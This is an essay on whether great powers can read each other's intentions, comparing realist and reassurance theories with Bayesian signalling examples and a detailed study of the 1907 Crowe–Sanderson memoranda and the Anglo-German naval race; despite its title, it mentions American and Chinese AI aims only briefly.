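# Whether great powers judged each other's intentions correctly: the historical evidence and what it implies for American and Chinese AI aims

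## What it means to judge a rival's intentions correctly

Great powers are states strong enough to threaten one another and to shape affairs far beyond their own borders. Their governments try hard to work out what the others want, because a powerful neighbour with modest aims and an equally powerful one bent on conquest call for nearly opposite policies. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether anyone can do this reliably. Some hold that a government can never learn enough about a rival to lower its guard, while others hold that a careful observer can learn a rival's intentions from its actions. Both camps argue from diplomatic history, mostly from Bismarck's wars in the 1860s to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. The disagreement now also bears on artificial intelligence, because the United States and China each have to guess what the other wants from it.

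### Intentions, capabilities and goals

A state's intentions are what it plans to do and under what conditions. Its capabilities are its military, economic and technical means of doing it. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Sebastian Rosato (2015) narrows intentions to plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1968) defined them more loosely, as the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future situations. He warned that these are usually not specific, worked-out plans, so leaders may not know what they would do.

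A state's goals are separate from its plans for reaching them. A state has limited aims if a rival could accept its goals without losing security or independence, and expansionist aims if it can reach its goals only by taking territory, independence or security from others. Rosato points out that a state that wants only safety may still plan to get it by eliminating its rivals, so knowing a state's goals is not enough to infer its plans.

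Whether a motive looks offensive can also depend on how far back one traces a government's reasons. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) gives the example of the missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962. Then-recent scholarship suggested that he sent them partly to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he seems to have cared about West Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and prop up East Germany. The United States could accept most of that, and in the 1970s it largely did.

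A correct prediction of one act does not show that the observer understood the rival. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to spread communism. According to Jervis, it now seems clear that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced that the Americans would not resist. Someone who had forecast the attack because they thought Stalin was a gambler would have predicted it correctly but overestimated his willingness to take risks.

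### The security dilemma

Both theories of intentions start from the security dilemma. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state has to provide its own defence. Many of the steps it takes to do so make other states less secure, and they arm in turn. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have wasted some money, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the author never considered the case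 in which neither side built. The author also treated a railway to the same place as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

Leaders who do not see the dilemma make it worse. They know that their own arms are for defence, assume that the other side knows it too, and conclude that anyone who objects must be planning an attack. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told US senators considering the NATO treaty that a country which felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. If both governments reason like this, each judges the other to be the aggressor and itself to be acting in defence. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) recounts that Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later explained the arms race before the First World War in much the same way.

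Rising hostility on both sides does not prove that a security dilemma caused it. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) describes a dispute about the Seven Years' War. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war, and that French and British efforts to settle a trivial quarrel turned it into a major one. Geoffrey Blainey replied that dominance in North America was at stake from the beginning. On Blainey's reading, the escalation exposed a real conflict that better mutual understanding would not have resolved. Jervis himself came to doubt that a security dilemma had caused the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin writes that this conclusion stunned him.

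### The case for realist uncertainty

Realist uncertainty is the view that states can never be confident enough of a rival's intentions to relax their guard. John Mearsheimer uses this uncertainty as one of five assumptions in an argument summarized in the Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, an account of a discussion of his book of the same name. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that all of them have some offensive military capability, that none can be certain of another's long-term intentions, that survival is their highest goal, and that they calculate rationally. He concludes that states fear each other and that each must rely on itself. Mearsheimer (2026) still describes great-power competition as endemic in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*.

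The assumption about intentions needs the most defending, and Rosato defends it by closing off the ways of learning one at a time. Direct knowledge fails because a handful of officials hold the plans, want to keep them secret and can lie about them. A rival's political system does not help much, since democratic leaders can talk their publics into using force, and states that share an ideology have fought each other. (His main example is Germany's war against four other liberal great powers from 1914, which depends on a generous idea of how liberal the Kaiser's Germany was.)

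The remaining evidence of a state's intentions is its behaviour. A state with peaceful plans could show them by cutting its forces, but great powers rarely do this because it might leave them exposed and look like weakness. It could buy only defensive weapons, but great powers need both offensive and defensive weapons for their many missions, and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed that governments could not tell the two kinds apart. It could join an institution that forbids aggression, but a powerful member can break the rules. Past conduct is a guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances at home and abroad.

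States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful until it is ready, and a peaceful state may want to look fierce to deter others. Even if an observer learned a rival's present plans exactly, those plans could change. New leaders come to power, old ones change their minds, and a shift in power or technology can prompt a government to rethink. Rosato considers future intentions by far the largest problem, and Jervis agrees that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

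Rosato concludes from this that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China keeps growing. He has since argued in a book that great powers distrusted each other even in periods famous for their trust. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to an earlier article of his on the same theme in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Most of Rosato's points are hard to dismiss, but they show only that each kind of evidence falls short of proof, and a government may not need proof to act differently.

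### The case for reassurance

According to reassurance theory, a state with limited aims can reveal them, despite the security dilemma, through actions that an expansionist state would avoid. Charles Glaser argued in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that anarchy does not automatically produce competition, because states that assess their rivals' motives properly can cooperate.

His theory divides adversaries into those that want only security and those that are greedy, meaning they want to overturn the status quo. A summary from George Washington University (2012) adds the other relevant variable, the relative ease of attack and defence. Where great distances or capable nuclear forces make defence easier, even a weaker state can hold off a stronger one, so it can show some restraint without relying on its rival's goodwill to survive. Judging the rival's type correctly matters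 a great deal for policy. The standard advice, as Glaser (2024) describes it in *Fear Factor*, is to deter a greedy state. With an insecure state, however, the security dilemma comes into play, and the same measures may frighten it further.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a formal model to show how costly signals can help an observer tell a state with limited aims from an expansionist one. A costly signal is an action that gives observers evidence of a state's aims because a state with different aims would lose or risk too much by taking it. Suppose a state pulls an invasion force back from a border. A state with limited aims did not plan to use that force, and the prospect of mutual cooperation may be worth the risk that the other side takes advantage. An expansionist state needs the force for its plans and values cooperation less than conquest, so it is less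 likely to withdraw. A withdrawal is therefore evidence of limited aims. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

Other scholars go further. In the strong version of their view, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it, a rational state with benign aims should always be able to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but not too much to risk. Yoder and Haynes also note that little empirical work examines when this actually happens between states.

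### What a signal is worth

An example with invented figures shows where the two theories differ. Suppose an observer starts at a 50% chance that its rival has limited aims. Among 200 such rivals, 100 would have limited aims and 100 would be expansionist. A friendly speech is easy to make, so 80 of the limited-aims states make one, and so do 40 of the expansionist states. Of the 120 states that make the speech, 80 have limited aims, so an observer who hears it should raise its estimate from 50% to about 67%.

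Withdrawing the invasion force is risky, so only 60 of the limited-aims states do it, and only 5 of the expansionists do. Of the 65 states that withdraw, 60 have limited aims, so an observer who sees a withdrawal should raise the probability that the state has limited aims from 50% to 92%.

The general rule is that the odds after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio. If *L* stands for limited aims, *E* for expansionist aims and *s* for the signal, then

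$$\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(E\mid s)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(E)}\times\frac{P(s\mid L)}{P(s\mid E)}$$

The speech has a ratio of 2 and the withdrawal a ratio of 12. What a state gives up by acting matters only because it makes the two rates differ more. The observer's starting estimate also matters. An observer who began at 10% would reach only 57% after the same withdrawal.

Both camps accept the rule, but they disagree about whether real actions ever have rates like 60 and 5. The numbers can be flawed in two ways.

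| Action | Limited-aims states that take it | Expansionist states that take it | Chance of limited aims if the rival acts | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly speech | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% | 25% |
| Withdrawal | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92% | 30% |
| Withdrawal, when expansionists copy it | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% | 36% |
| Withdrawal, when limited-aims states fear to make it | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 55% | 50% |

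Hostile states have more reason to imitate benign ones when the government judging them rewards good behaviour. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models this and finds a trade-off. A government that repays every cooperative step gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate for now, which is useful, but it learns less about their intentions from that cooperation.

Rosato's objection is about fear, and Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, makes it somewhat more precise. When defence has the advantage, all states tend to buy defensive weapons, so an observer learns little from those purchases, and only a large concession would reveal a state's motives. Montgomery finds that states can show benign motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. These conditions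 are restrictive but can be met. His examples range from the Anglo-German naval race to Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts.

A series of easy gestures does not provide independent evidence of moderation, because a state feigning moderation would make all of them. If three speeches were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, they would raise the observer's confidence that the rival is moderate from 50% to 89%.

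Even if the probability that a rival is moderate really is 92%, that may not be enough to justify trusting it. If the harm from trusting an expansionist state would be ten times the benefit of cooperating with a moderate one, the observer needs to be 91% sure before relaxing. At twenty times, it needs to be 95% sure. Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars is consistent with this reasoning. Austria was surrounded by strong powers, so it could not wait for an aggressor to reveal itself as Britain could, protected by the sea.

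The probability also falls as the observer looks further ahead. Suppose that a state with limited aims has a 3% chance each year of turning expansionist, and ignore changes in the other direction. A 92% probability that the state has limited aims today then implies about a 68% probability that it will have them in ten years. This drop lends serious support to the realists, but 68% is still well above the 50% the observer started with.

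### Scoring the judgement afterwards

A government misreads a rival when it judges the rival's intentions to be different from what the rival's own records later show. Historians can sometimes read those records, which no government at the time could do. R. W. Seton-Watson studied the Eastern crisis of 1877–78 and concluded that Disraeli's government had greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions. He thought the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most confirmed Russophobe in the cabinet. Russia's behaviour alone could hardly have settled the question because, as Jervis says, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss.

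In most cases, hindsight makes the right answer look obvious, when the evidence at the time may have supported the wrong one just as well or better. Jervis compares this to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close up and a basketball far off can form the same image on the retina, and nobody would call the observer foolish for picking the wrong one. He also argues that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each ambiguous report into his existing beliefs much as Neville Chamberlain did. Robert Vansittart at the Foreign Office was also right, and his explanation was that he knew the Germans better than the service departments did. Historians need to assess whether a judgement was correct, meaning that it matched the rival's intentions, separately from whether it was reasonable, meaning that the available evidence supported it. A record of correct judgements may owe a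 fair amount to luck.

Probabilistic judgments are also hard to check. An analyst who says that a rival is probably aggressive is not necessarily wrong if the rival turns out to be harmless. Only a long run of cases could show whether such estimates are accurate, and there have been few great-power rivalries. The studied cases are also skewed, because scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships.

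It can also be unclear whose intentions count as the rival's, since its cabinet, general staff and foreign ministry may want different things. Some historians, for example, explain Soviet foreign policy largely by power struggles inside the Politburo. The observing government may be just as divided. In other cases, the rival had no settled aim to judge. Jervis thinks a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even with every relevant record open, and historians with access to the German and Soviet archives still argue about whether those states sought security or domination.

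A judgement of a rival's intentions is hardest to assess when the judgement itself changed those intentions. In the autumn of 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on China's border, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility, although the advance itself had given China a reason to fight. Khrushchev described a similar effect of Soviet policy in 1957, when he told a closed party meeting that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran into the arms of the Americans and the British. In such cases, documents written after the event may confirm a suspicion that was false when first voiced, so a document's date matters as much as its contents.

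Four questions help to keep all this apart in any given case:

- Who judged, and what exactly did they judge: a long-term goal, a plan, or the next move?
- What evidence did they have at the time, and could a rival with different aims have produced the same evidence?
- What do the rival's own archives show about its aims at that date, and how far did its leaders agree on them?
- Did policy follow from the judgement?

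Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, once argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. He reasoned that it would need them if the Russians were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they were not. A government that reasons this way will arm whatever its analysts report, so the quality of their judgement makes no difference to what it does. Perle also left out the danger described by the security dilemma, that the Russians might see the weapons as a threat.

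## Britain and Germany before 1914: the Crowe and Sanderson memoranda

Early in 1907, two British officials reviewed the same twenty years of dealings with Germany and disagreed about what they showed. Eyre Crowe was a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, with a German mother and a German wife. Thomas Sanderson had been the office's permanent under-secretary, its highest civil servant, until 1906. Both wrote in secret for colleagues, so neither was trying to impress the public. Historians can now compare their judgements with the German files.

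Crowe's memorandum followed a crisis over Morocco. Britain and France had settled their main colonial quarrels in April 1904, in the agreements known as the Entente Cordiale. The next year Germany challenged France's position in Morocco, and its threats forced the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, to resign. But at the Algeciras conference of 1906 Britain backed France, and Germany had to make concessions. Crowe (1907), in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, argued that the entente had begun as a friendly settlement of particular disputes, and that Germany's attempt to break it up had made it partly anti-German.

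### Crowe's two hypotheses

Crowe started from Britain's own position. A state supreme at sea is the neighbour of every country with a coast, so its power naturally arouses jealousy and fear. Britain could avoid a coalition against it only by siding with what most nations wanted, above all their independence and, after that, free trade. It therefore had to oppose any state that threatened to dominate the others. (Crowe thought this almost a law of nature, which was a convenient thing for a British official to believe.)

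Crowe then listed Germany's demands since 1884, when Bismarck began to take colonies. The list included South-West Africa, New Guinea, Zanzibar, Samoa, the Transvaal and China, and Crowe found much the same sequence each time. Germany opened with a hostile act, British ministers were indignant but gave way, and both governments declared themselves friends again. In 1898, for example, Britain agreed that Germany could have certain Portuguese colonies if Portugal ever lost them, in return for an end to German interference in the Transvaal. Barely a year later, with the Boer War about to start, Kaiser Wilhelm II threatened to reconsider his attitude to the war unless he got Samoa, and Britain gave way.

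Crowe thought that two hypotheses could explain this record. The first, which may be called the design hypothesis, was that Germany was deliberately working towards hegemony, first in Europe and eventually in the world, and was building a navy to overawe any possible enemy. He saw an obvious flaw in this. A government with such a plan would do everything it could to keep Britain friendly and unsuspecting until the fleet was ready, but the German government had done nearly the opposite. Crowe also cited the historian Hans Delbrück, who had warned his fellow Germans that conquests like Napoleon's would provoke the same kind of coalition against them. Crowe inferred that responsible German statesmen must know this too.

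According to the drift hypothesis, Germany had no plan. On this view, Bismarck had bullied Britain to push it towards his Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy, much as he had bullied the smaller German states before 1866 in the hope that they would follow Prussia for the sake of peace and quiet. (Most of them sided with Austria when war came.) His successors went on bullying Britain but forgot why he had done it. Crowe compared them to a professional blackmailer, who comes back with higher demands after each payment. He used the comparison to illustrate how a government without a grand design might behave, although Classics of Strategy, a website about strategic writing, presents it as the memorandum's main contention.

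Crowe's summary described the drift hypothesis more kindly. In this version, Germany was peacefully promoting its trade and culture, and leaving open whether great changes in the world might one day bring it more political control. This Germany is unlike the blackmailer and much closer to the state with limited aims in reassurance theory. Crowe did not discuss the difference, probably because he thought a British government did not have to choose between his hypotheses.

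Crowe gave two reasons. Peaceful growth could turn into a deliberate bid for domination at any stage, and a dominant position that Germany reached without planning would threaten other countries as much as one it had planned. In either case, he added, Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford.

This last remark undercuts Crowe's earlier use of the navy as evidence of a design. If Germany would build the fleet under either hypothesis, the fleet doesn't help an observer tell which one is true. The bluster counts against a design, because a planner would have avoided it. Crowe's own evidence therefore leans towards drift, and his case for firmness rests on what German power would make possible, whatever Germany wanted. Rosato and Mearsheimer reason in much the same way.

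As a general rule, the argument would also have applied to the United States, yet in these same years Britain was giving way to the Americans in the Caribbean and over the Alaskan border, and it did not build warships to counter their fleet. Crowe's fear makes sense only for a state close to the British coast that might combine the strongest army in Europe with the strongest navy. He made roughly this point when he wrote that such a combination would compel the rest of the world to unite against it.

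Crowe recommended a milder policy than his memorandum's reputation suggests. Britain should not obstruct German trade, coaling stations or harbours unless they harmed British interests or breached treaty obligations. It should not try to dictate the size of the German fleet, because that would only make Germany keep building. Instead it should build two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that they could not win the race, and it should stop making concessions without getting something in return. His precedent was Fashoda on the upper Nile, where Britain refused to give way to France in 1898 after years of concessions. France resented this for a while, but relations then became better than before.

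One policy can suit both hypotheses only if firmness does no harm when the rival is harmless. Crowe trusted courtesy to prevent that harm, but he did not consider how two British battleships for every German one would look to a German naval officer.

### Sanderson's reply and Crowe's comments

Sanderson's successor, Charles Hardinge, thought the memorandum might interest him and gave him a copy. Sanderson answered on 21 February 1907 in 28 numbered paragraphs, and Crowe wrote comments in the margin. In most of the paragraphs, Sanderson disputes Crowe's account of particular episodes. Gooch and Temperley (1928) printed the paragraphs and comments side by side in *British Documents on the Origins of the War 1898-1914*.

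| Episode | Sanderson's reply | Crowe's comment |
|---|---|---|
| First colonies, 1884 | Bismarck did not deceive the British ambassador. He disliked colonies, found the movement for them too strong, explained his dilemma and asked for support. | The dispatch in which Bismarck claimed to have explained himself never reached the British government. |
| Offers of alliance after 1885 | There is no foundation for the story of repeated German proposals. | In 1895 the German ambassador spoke of eight years of strenuous efforts. |
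| Zanzibar | Germany, unlike Britain and France, had never promised to respect the sultan's lands. Britain has no claim to a monopoly in Africa. | Germany could have had nearly all it wanted by asking in a friendly way. |
| British lease of a strip of the Congo, 1894 | The strip would have put Britain on the western border of German East Africa as well as the northern and south-western ones. | The Germans relied on an undertaking by Lord Salisbury, who could not recall giving it. |
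| The Transvaal | Germany courted the Boers to get a share of Portugal's colonies, and dropped them after the agreement of 1898. | This confirms the theory of blackmail. Britain bought off hostility and did not obtain friendship. |
| Searches of German ships in the Boer War | Britain seized three mail ships almost at once and found nothing on the two it searched. It would have called such treatment intolerable. | Britain waived its right of search as a favour, and the Kaiser used the favour to stir up feeling against it. |
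| China, 1900 | German conduct was shifty, but the agreement did Britain no harm. | Britain made a gratuitous concession and got less than nothing for it. |
| Morocco, 1904–06 | Delcassé ignored Germany while he worked to isolate it, so its anger was not surprising. | Germany had repeatedly declared that it had only economic interests there. |

Crowe had the stronger case in several of these exchanges. Sanderson was writing largely from memory and was badly wrong about the alliance talks. Crowe had seen a 1901 draft treaty with Germany in Sanderson's own handwriting. Sanderson's points about British conduct are harder to dismiss, and Crowe often did not answer them. Over Samoa, for example, Sanderson had the impression that Salisbury conceded Britain's claims to Germany while doing his best to rouse American opposition, and that the Germans probably knew. If he was right, German complaints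 of unfair treatment were at least partly sincere. Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister, thought the quarrel over Bismarck's honesty was largely about wording, since both men believed Bismarck had done wrong and Crowe only judged him more harshly.

They also disagreed about whether Germany had plotted against Britain during the Boer War. Sanderson believed that Germany had declined a Russian invitation to join a European league that would press mediation on Britain. Crowe replied that Germany had itself sounded out France and Russia about attacking Britain. His evidence came partly from Delcassé, who told a British official in about November 1905 that the Kaiser had called the war a unique opportunity. But Delcassé also said, in the account printed by Gooch and Temperley, that he and the Russian foreign minister had concluded that Germany wanted them to make the hostile move so that it could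 inform London and claim a reward. Delcassé had just lost his post under German pressure, which is a reason to be cautious about his story. In April 1900 Salisbury doubted that France and Russia had ever made Germany a real proposal.

Near the end of his paper, Sanderson argued more broadly that Germany's arrogance and scheming were no surprise, because the empire was 35 years old, flushed with success, and lay between two powerful and discontented neighbours. If taking territory was immoral, he thought, Germany's sins since 1871 were light beside Britain's. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawling over the globe with gouty fingers and toes, which nobody could approach "without eliciting a scream". He expected German public opinion to become a restraining influence in time. Crowe answered that he saw no sign of this and would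 not build plans on it.

Crowe and Sanderson gave nearly the same advice. Sanderson wanted Britain to consult Germany early, to state frankly what it could accept, and to leave Germany room to expand where no important British interest was at stake. Like Crowe, he opposed making any important concession unless Britain got something in return. Crowe wrote beside most of Sanderson's final paragraph that he agreed and had said practically the same. Neither man claimed to know that Germany was planning a war. Sanderson thought it would be irrational for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain, though it might want to be in a stronger position if one came.

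Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, treated the two papers very differently. In January he called Crowe's memorandum most valuable, praised its account of past incidents as a guide to policy, and directed that it go to the prime minister and four other ministers. He did not say which of Crowe's hypotheses he accepted. Hardinge forwarded Sanderson's reply in February, remarking that Sanderson had taken up the cudgels for Germany and that he himself meant to do nothing more with it. Grey wrote, "It may all come to rest now." Grey kept the original reply among his private papers, and the Foreign Office printed it only in September 1908, for confidential circulation. The ministers who read Crowe's memorandum in 1907 probably never saw Sanderson's reply.

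British policy did not begin with Crowe's memorandum. British and French officers had started secret military talks in January 1906, with the Foreign Office's approval, a year before he wrote it.

Fitzmaurice thought Crowe had perhaps underrated the Kaiser himself, who was like "a cat in a cupboard" and might jump out anywhere. Frank Lascelles, the British ambassador in Berlin, took a calmer view in his report for 1906, noting that the Kaiser had reigned for nineteen years without breaking the peace, despite having opportunities to do so. Crowe wrote in the margin that these had not been opportunities to fight with a reasonable certainty of winning, so the record was consistent with either a peaceful ruler or a patient aggressor. Lascelles also supplied some evidence that German policy was drifting rather than following a plan. Two people who sailed with the Kaiser in 1905 told Lascelles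 that the Kaiser had decided against making the visit to Tangier that set off the Morocco crisis, and went only because of reports from Berlin.

### What the fleet was for

The German files support a firmer judgment about the navy than Crowe could make. According to *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, Tirpitz told a retired general in February 1896, a year before he took charge of naval building, that Germany's value as an ally often rested on its navy, not its army. He also thought a ruthless Britain would rather have Germany as an enemy than as a strict neutral, which would profit as a trading rival while others fought.

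In his 1897 memorandum, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, Tirpitz named Britain as Germany's "most dangerous enemy" and wanted naval force against it as a "political power factor". He asked for battleships that would be most effective between Heligoland and the Thames.

His office's budget department set out the reasoning, later known as the risk theory, in a draft of February 1900 that German History in Documents and Images prints as *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900). The department argued that Germany could not cripple British trade because it lacked overseas bases, but that Britain had no army capable of protecting the country if its home fleet lost. If Germany built a battle fleet strong enough to take on the home fleet, Britain would not attack, because doing so would put both its fleet and its coast at risk. Under the navy law of 1898 the German battle fleet was a third as strong as Britain's,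 and the amendment then in preparation would make it two-thirds as strong. The department expected Britain to fall behind because it had so many old ships to replace and trouble finding crews.

The law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled the number. Amendments in 1906, 1908 and 1912 added ships or sped up their replacement, until the plan stood at 61 capital ships, 40 small cruisers, 144 torpedo boats and 72 submarines.

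These records establish that Germany built its fleet against Britain and did not admit this in public, but they do not establish a plan to conquer Britain. The 1900 draft was about securing Germany against a British attack. Tirpitz also wanted leverage, since a Britain afraid to risk its fleet would have to let Germany become a world power. Neither of Crowe's hypotheses quite fits this. Germany had a long-term design, but its purpose was to deter and coerce, and only part of the government followed it. Tirpitz needed years of quiet while his fleet was still weak, but the Kaiser's speeches and the foreign ministry's bullying kept disrupting it. Crowe saw this kind of inconsistency as a flaw in the design hypothesis, and it was a real flaw in German policy.

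Germany's risk theory could work only if Germany was able to threaten the fleet that protected Britain from invasion and starvation, so alarming Britain was part of the plan. The naval race was therefore not a pure security dilemma either, because in a pure security dilemma neither side means to alarm the other.

Tirpitz misjudged how Britain would respond. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and according to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?*, Tirpitz believed that Britain could neither pay for so many nor crew them. Britain built more ships than Germany and kept making them bigger, faster and more expensive. By August 1914 it had ordered 32 battleships of the modern type that began with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. In *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) maintained that the British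 had not taken his programme seriously at first because they thought Germany lacked the money and experience. This fits poorly with Seligmann's point that British naval intelligence was writing assessments of the German danger from the start of the century.

Crowe's forecast about the race was too hopeful as well. Germany passed two more naval amendments after he wrote, although Britain kept its lead.

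In February 1912 R. B. Haldane, Britain's war secretary and one of the ministers whom Grey had listed to receive Crowe's memorandum, went to Berlin to try to slow the German naval programme. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a promise of British neutrality in a continental war. Grey would promise only that Britain would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the Reichstag passed the new naval amendment that year. Cutting the programme would have been a credible sign of limited aims. Germany's refusal is only weak evidence of expansionist aims, because a merely frightened Germany, with France on one side and Russia on the other, would also have wanted British neutrality first. The two governments could still negotiate, and in 1913 and 1914 they reached draft agreements about the Portuguese colonies and the Baghdad railway.

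### How Berlin read London

German leaders made two opposite mistakes about Britain. They feared that it would attack without warning in peacetime, and they hoped that it would stay out of a European war.

German fear of a British attack had a precedent in 1807, when the Royal Navy bombarded neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Many Germans expected the same at Kiel, and Seligmann compares this "Copenhagen complex" with the British novels of the time about a German invasion. Late in 1904, British newspapers close to Admiral John Fisher, the new head of the Royal Navy, began to recommend destroying the German fleet before it grew. Bernhard von Bülow, then the German chancellor, told Lascelles that many Germans expected an attack, and privately told a colleague that the Kaiser and responsible naval and military authorities had expected one too. The Kaiser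 had his staffs study seizing Denmark to close the Baltic. British ministers could hardly believe that the fear was sincere, and the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, thought the Germans ludicrously sensitive.

The Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack, so this was a misreading, but the Germans had some grounds for it. Fisher had talked to the king about taking the German ships at Kiel, and he repeated the story to a journalist he barely knew. In February 1905 a civil lord of the Admiralty said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read about the war in the newspapers. Fisher probably wanted his talk to reach Berlin as a deterrent. It frightened the Germans, but it also gave them a reason to want more ships.

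Britain had its own false alarm in 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that materials were already arriving in November 1908 for German battleships not due to be started until April 1909. The British reasonably supposed that ships begun early would be finished early, and the government eventually ordered eight new battleships instead of four. The German ships did not join the fleet ahead of time. Britain had overestimated how soon Germany would have them, even though battleships are far easier to count than AI systems.

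Germany's hope that Britain would stay neutral goes back at least to the Morocco crisis. According to Crowe, Friedrich von Holstein of the German foreign ministry had staked his reputation on the prediction that no British government would stand by France if Germany frightened Britain enough. German delegates at Algeciras were still inviting Britain to join Germany against France. Bülow had supported Holstein throughout, but dismissed him when the policy failed.

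In November 1912, with a Balkan war threatening to spread, the Kaiser ordered his ambassador in London to find out at once which side England would take (order quoted in Röhl 2014, *War postponed*). Within weeks, Haldane told the ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would come to France's aid if Germany attacked it, because Britain could not tolerate a disturbance of the European balance of power.

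On 8 December the Kaiser summoned Tirpitz, two other admirals and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to what historians call the War Council. One of the admirals, Müller (1912), wrote in a diary entry, *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, that the Kaiser welcomed Haldane's message as a clarification and told the navy to prepare for war against England. Moltke thought war was inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because its opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller concluded that the meeting had produced almost no results, and noted that Moltke had not then proposed an ultimatum to Russia or France.

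The date is weak evidence that Germany decided on war in December 1912, although some historians have made much of the fact that June 1914 came a year and a half later. The chancellor was not in the room, and Müller, who would have noticed a decision for war, recorded none. His entry is much better evidence that Moltke, the head of the army, favoured a war because he feared decline. It is weak evidence about whether Crowe was right, because Moltke's views in 1912 do not show what Bülow wanted in 1907. In the nearly six years between the two documents, Britain had reached its own agreement with Russia and the Germans had come to feel encircled.

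Bethmann kept hoping for British neutrality despite Haldane's warning to Lichnowsky. At the end of July 1914 he offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed out of the war, but he would not promise the same for the French colonies, and Grey refused. Bethmann had been slow to believe the warning, but British intentions were also hard to judge because the cabinet had not yet decided in July what to do. It remained divided until the first days of August, and several ministers came round only when Germany threatened Belgium.

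### The dispute among historians

Fritz Fischer gave the most damaging account of German aims in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (first published in German in 1961). He argued that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe, and relied heavily on a programme of annexations and economic control that Bethmann approved in September 1914. Fischer later treated the War Council as a step towards a planned war, and Röhl similarly argues that the meeting postponed the war. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), gave more weight to Germany's economic growth but agreed that its attempt to change the existing order, above all with the fleet, drove Britain and Germany apart. If these historians are right, Crowe was right on the most important point.

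Niall Ferguson replied in *The Pity of War* (1998) that the September programme came after Britain had entered the war, and that German aims would have been more modest if Britain had stayed neutral. He thought Crowe and Grey had imagined a Napoleonic threat from Germany. John Charmley, in *Splendid Isolation?* (1999), blamed Grey for tying Britain to France and Russia. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility for the war among several governments.

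Zara Steiner, in *The Foreign Office and Foreign Policy* (1969), describes how administrative reforms gave men such as Crowe more time and standing to offer advice. T. G. Otte's *The Foreign Office Mind* (2011) traces a change of generation, with Sanderson in the older group and Crowe in the younger. Andreas Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, questions whether the German fleet caused Britain's turn towards France and Russia.

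Ferguson is right about the dates. A programme drawn up five weeks into a war cannot by itself establish German aims before it. The claim that the German fleet hardly troubled the Royal Navy is weaker. The naval historians who make it argue that British admirals worried mainly about French and Russian cruisers raiding trade, and that Fisher meant to rely on torpedo craft and battle cruisers instead of battleships. Seligmann answers that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, that Britain's North Sea coast was badly exposed to German ports, and that Britain competed with Germany mostly in battleships. His count of 32 battleships in 1914 does not explain why Britain came to terms with France ten years earlier, so Rose's doubts about the origins of the entente remain reasonable.

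No document can settle whether Germany would have stopped at modest gains if Britain had stayed neutral, because German leaders had not decided what they would want after a victory. For January 1907, the record better fits the unflattering version of the drift hypothesis, in which Germany was following a confused policy rather than a plan. Bülow and Holstein had blundered over Morocco, the Kaiser had not wanted to land there, and the naval programme was the only consistent policy. Crowe described this possibility well but told ministers they did not need to know whether it was true.

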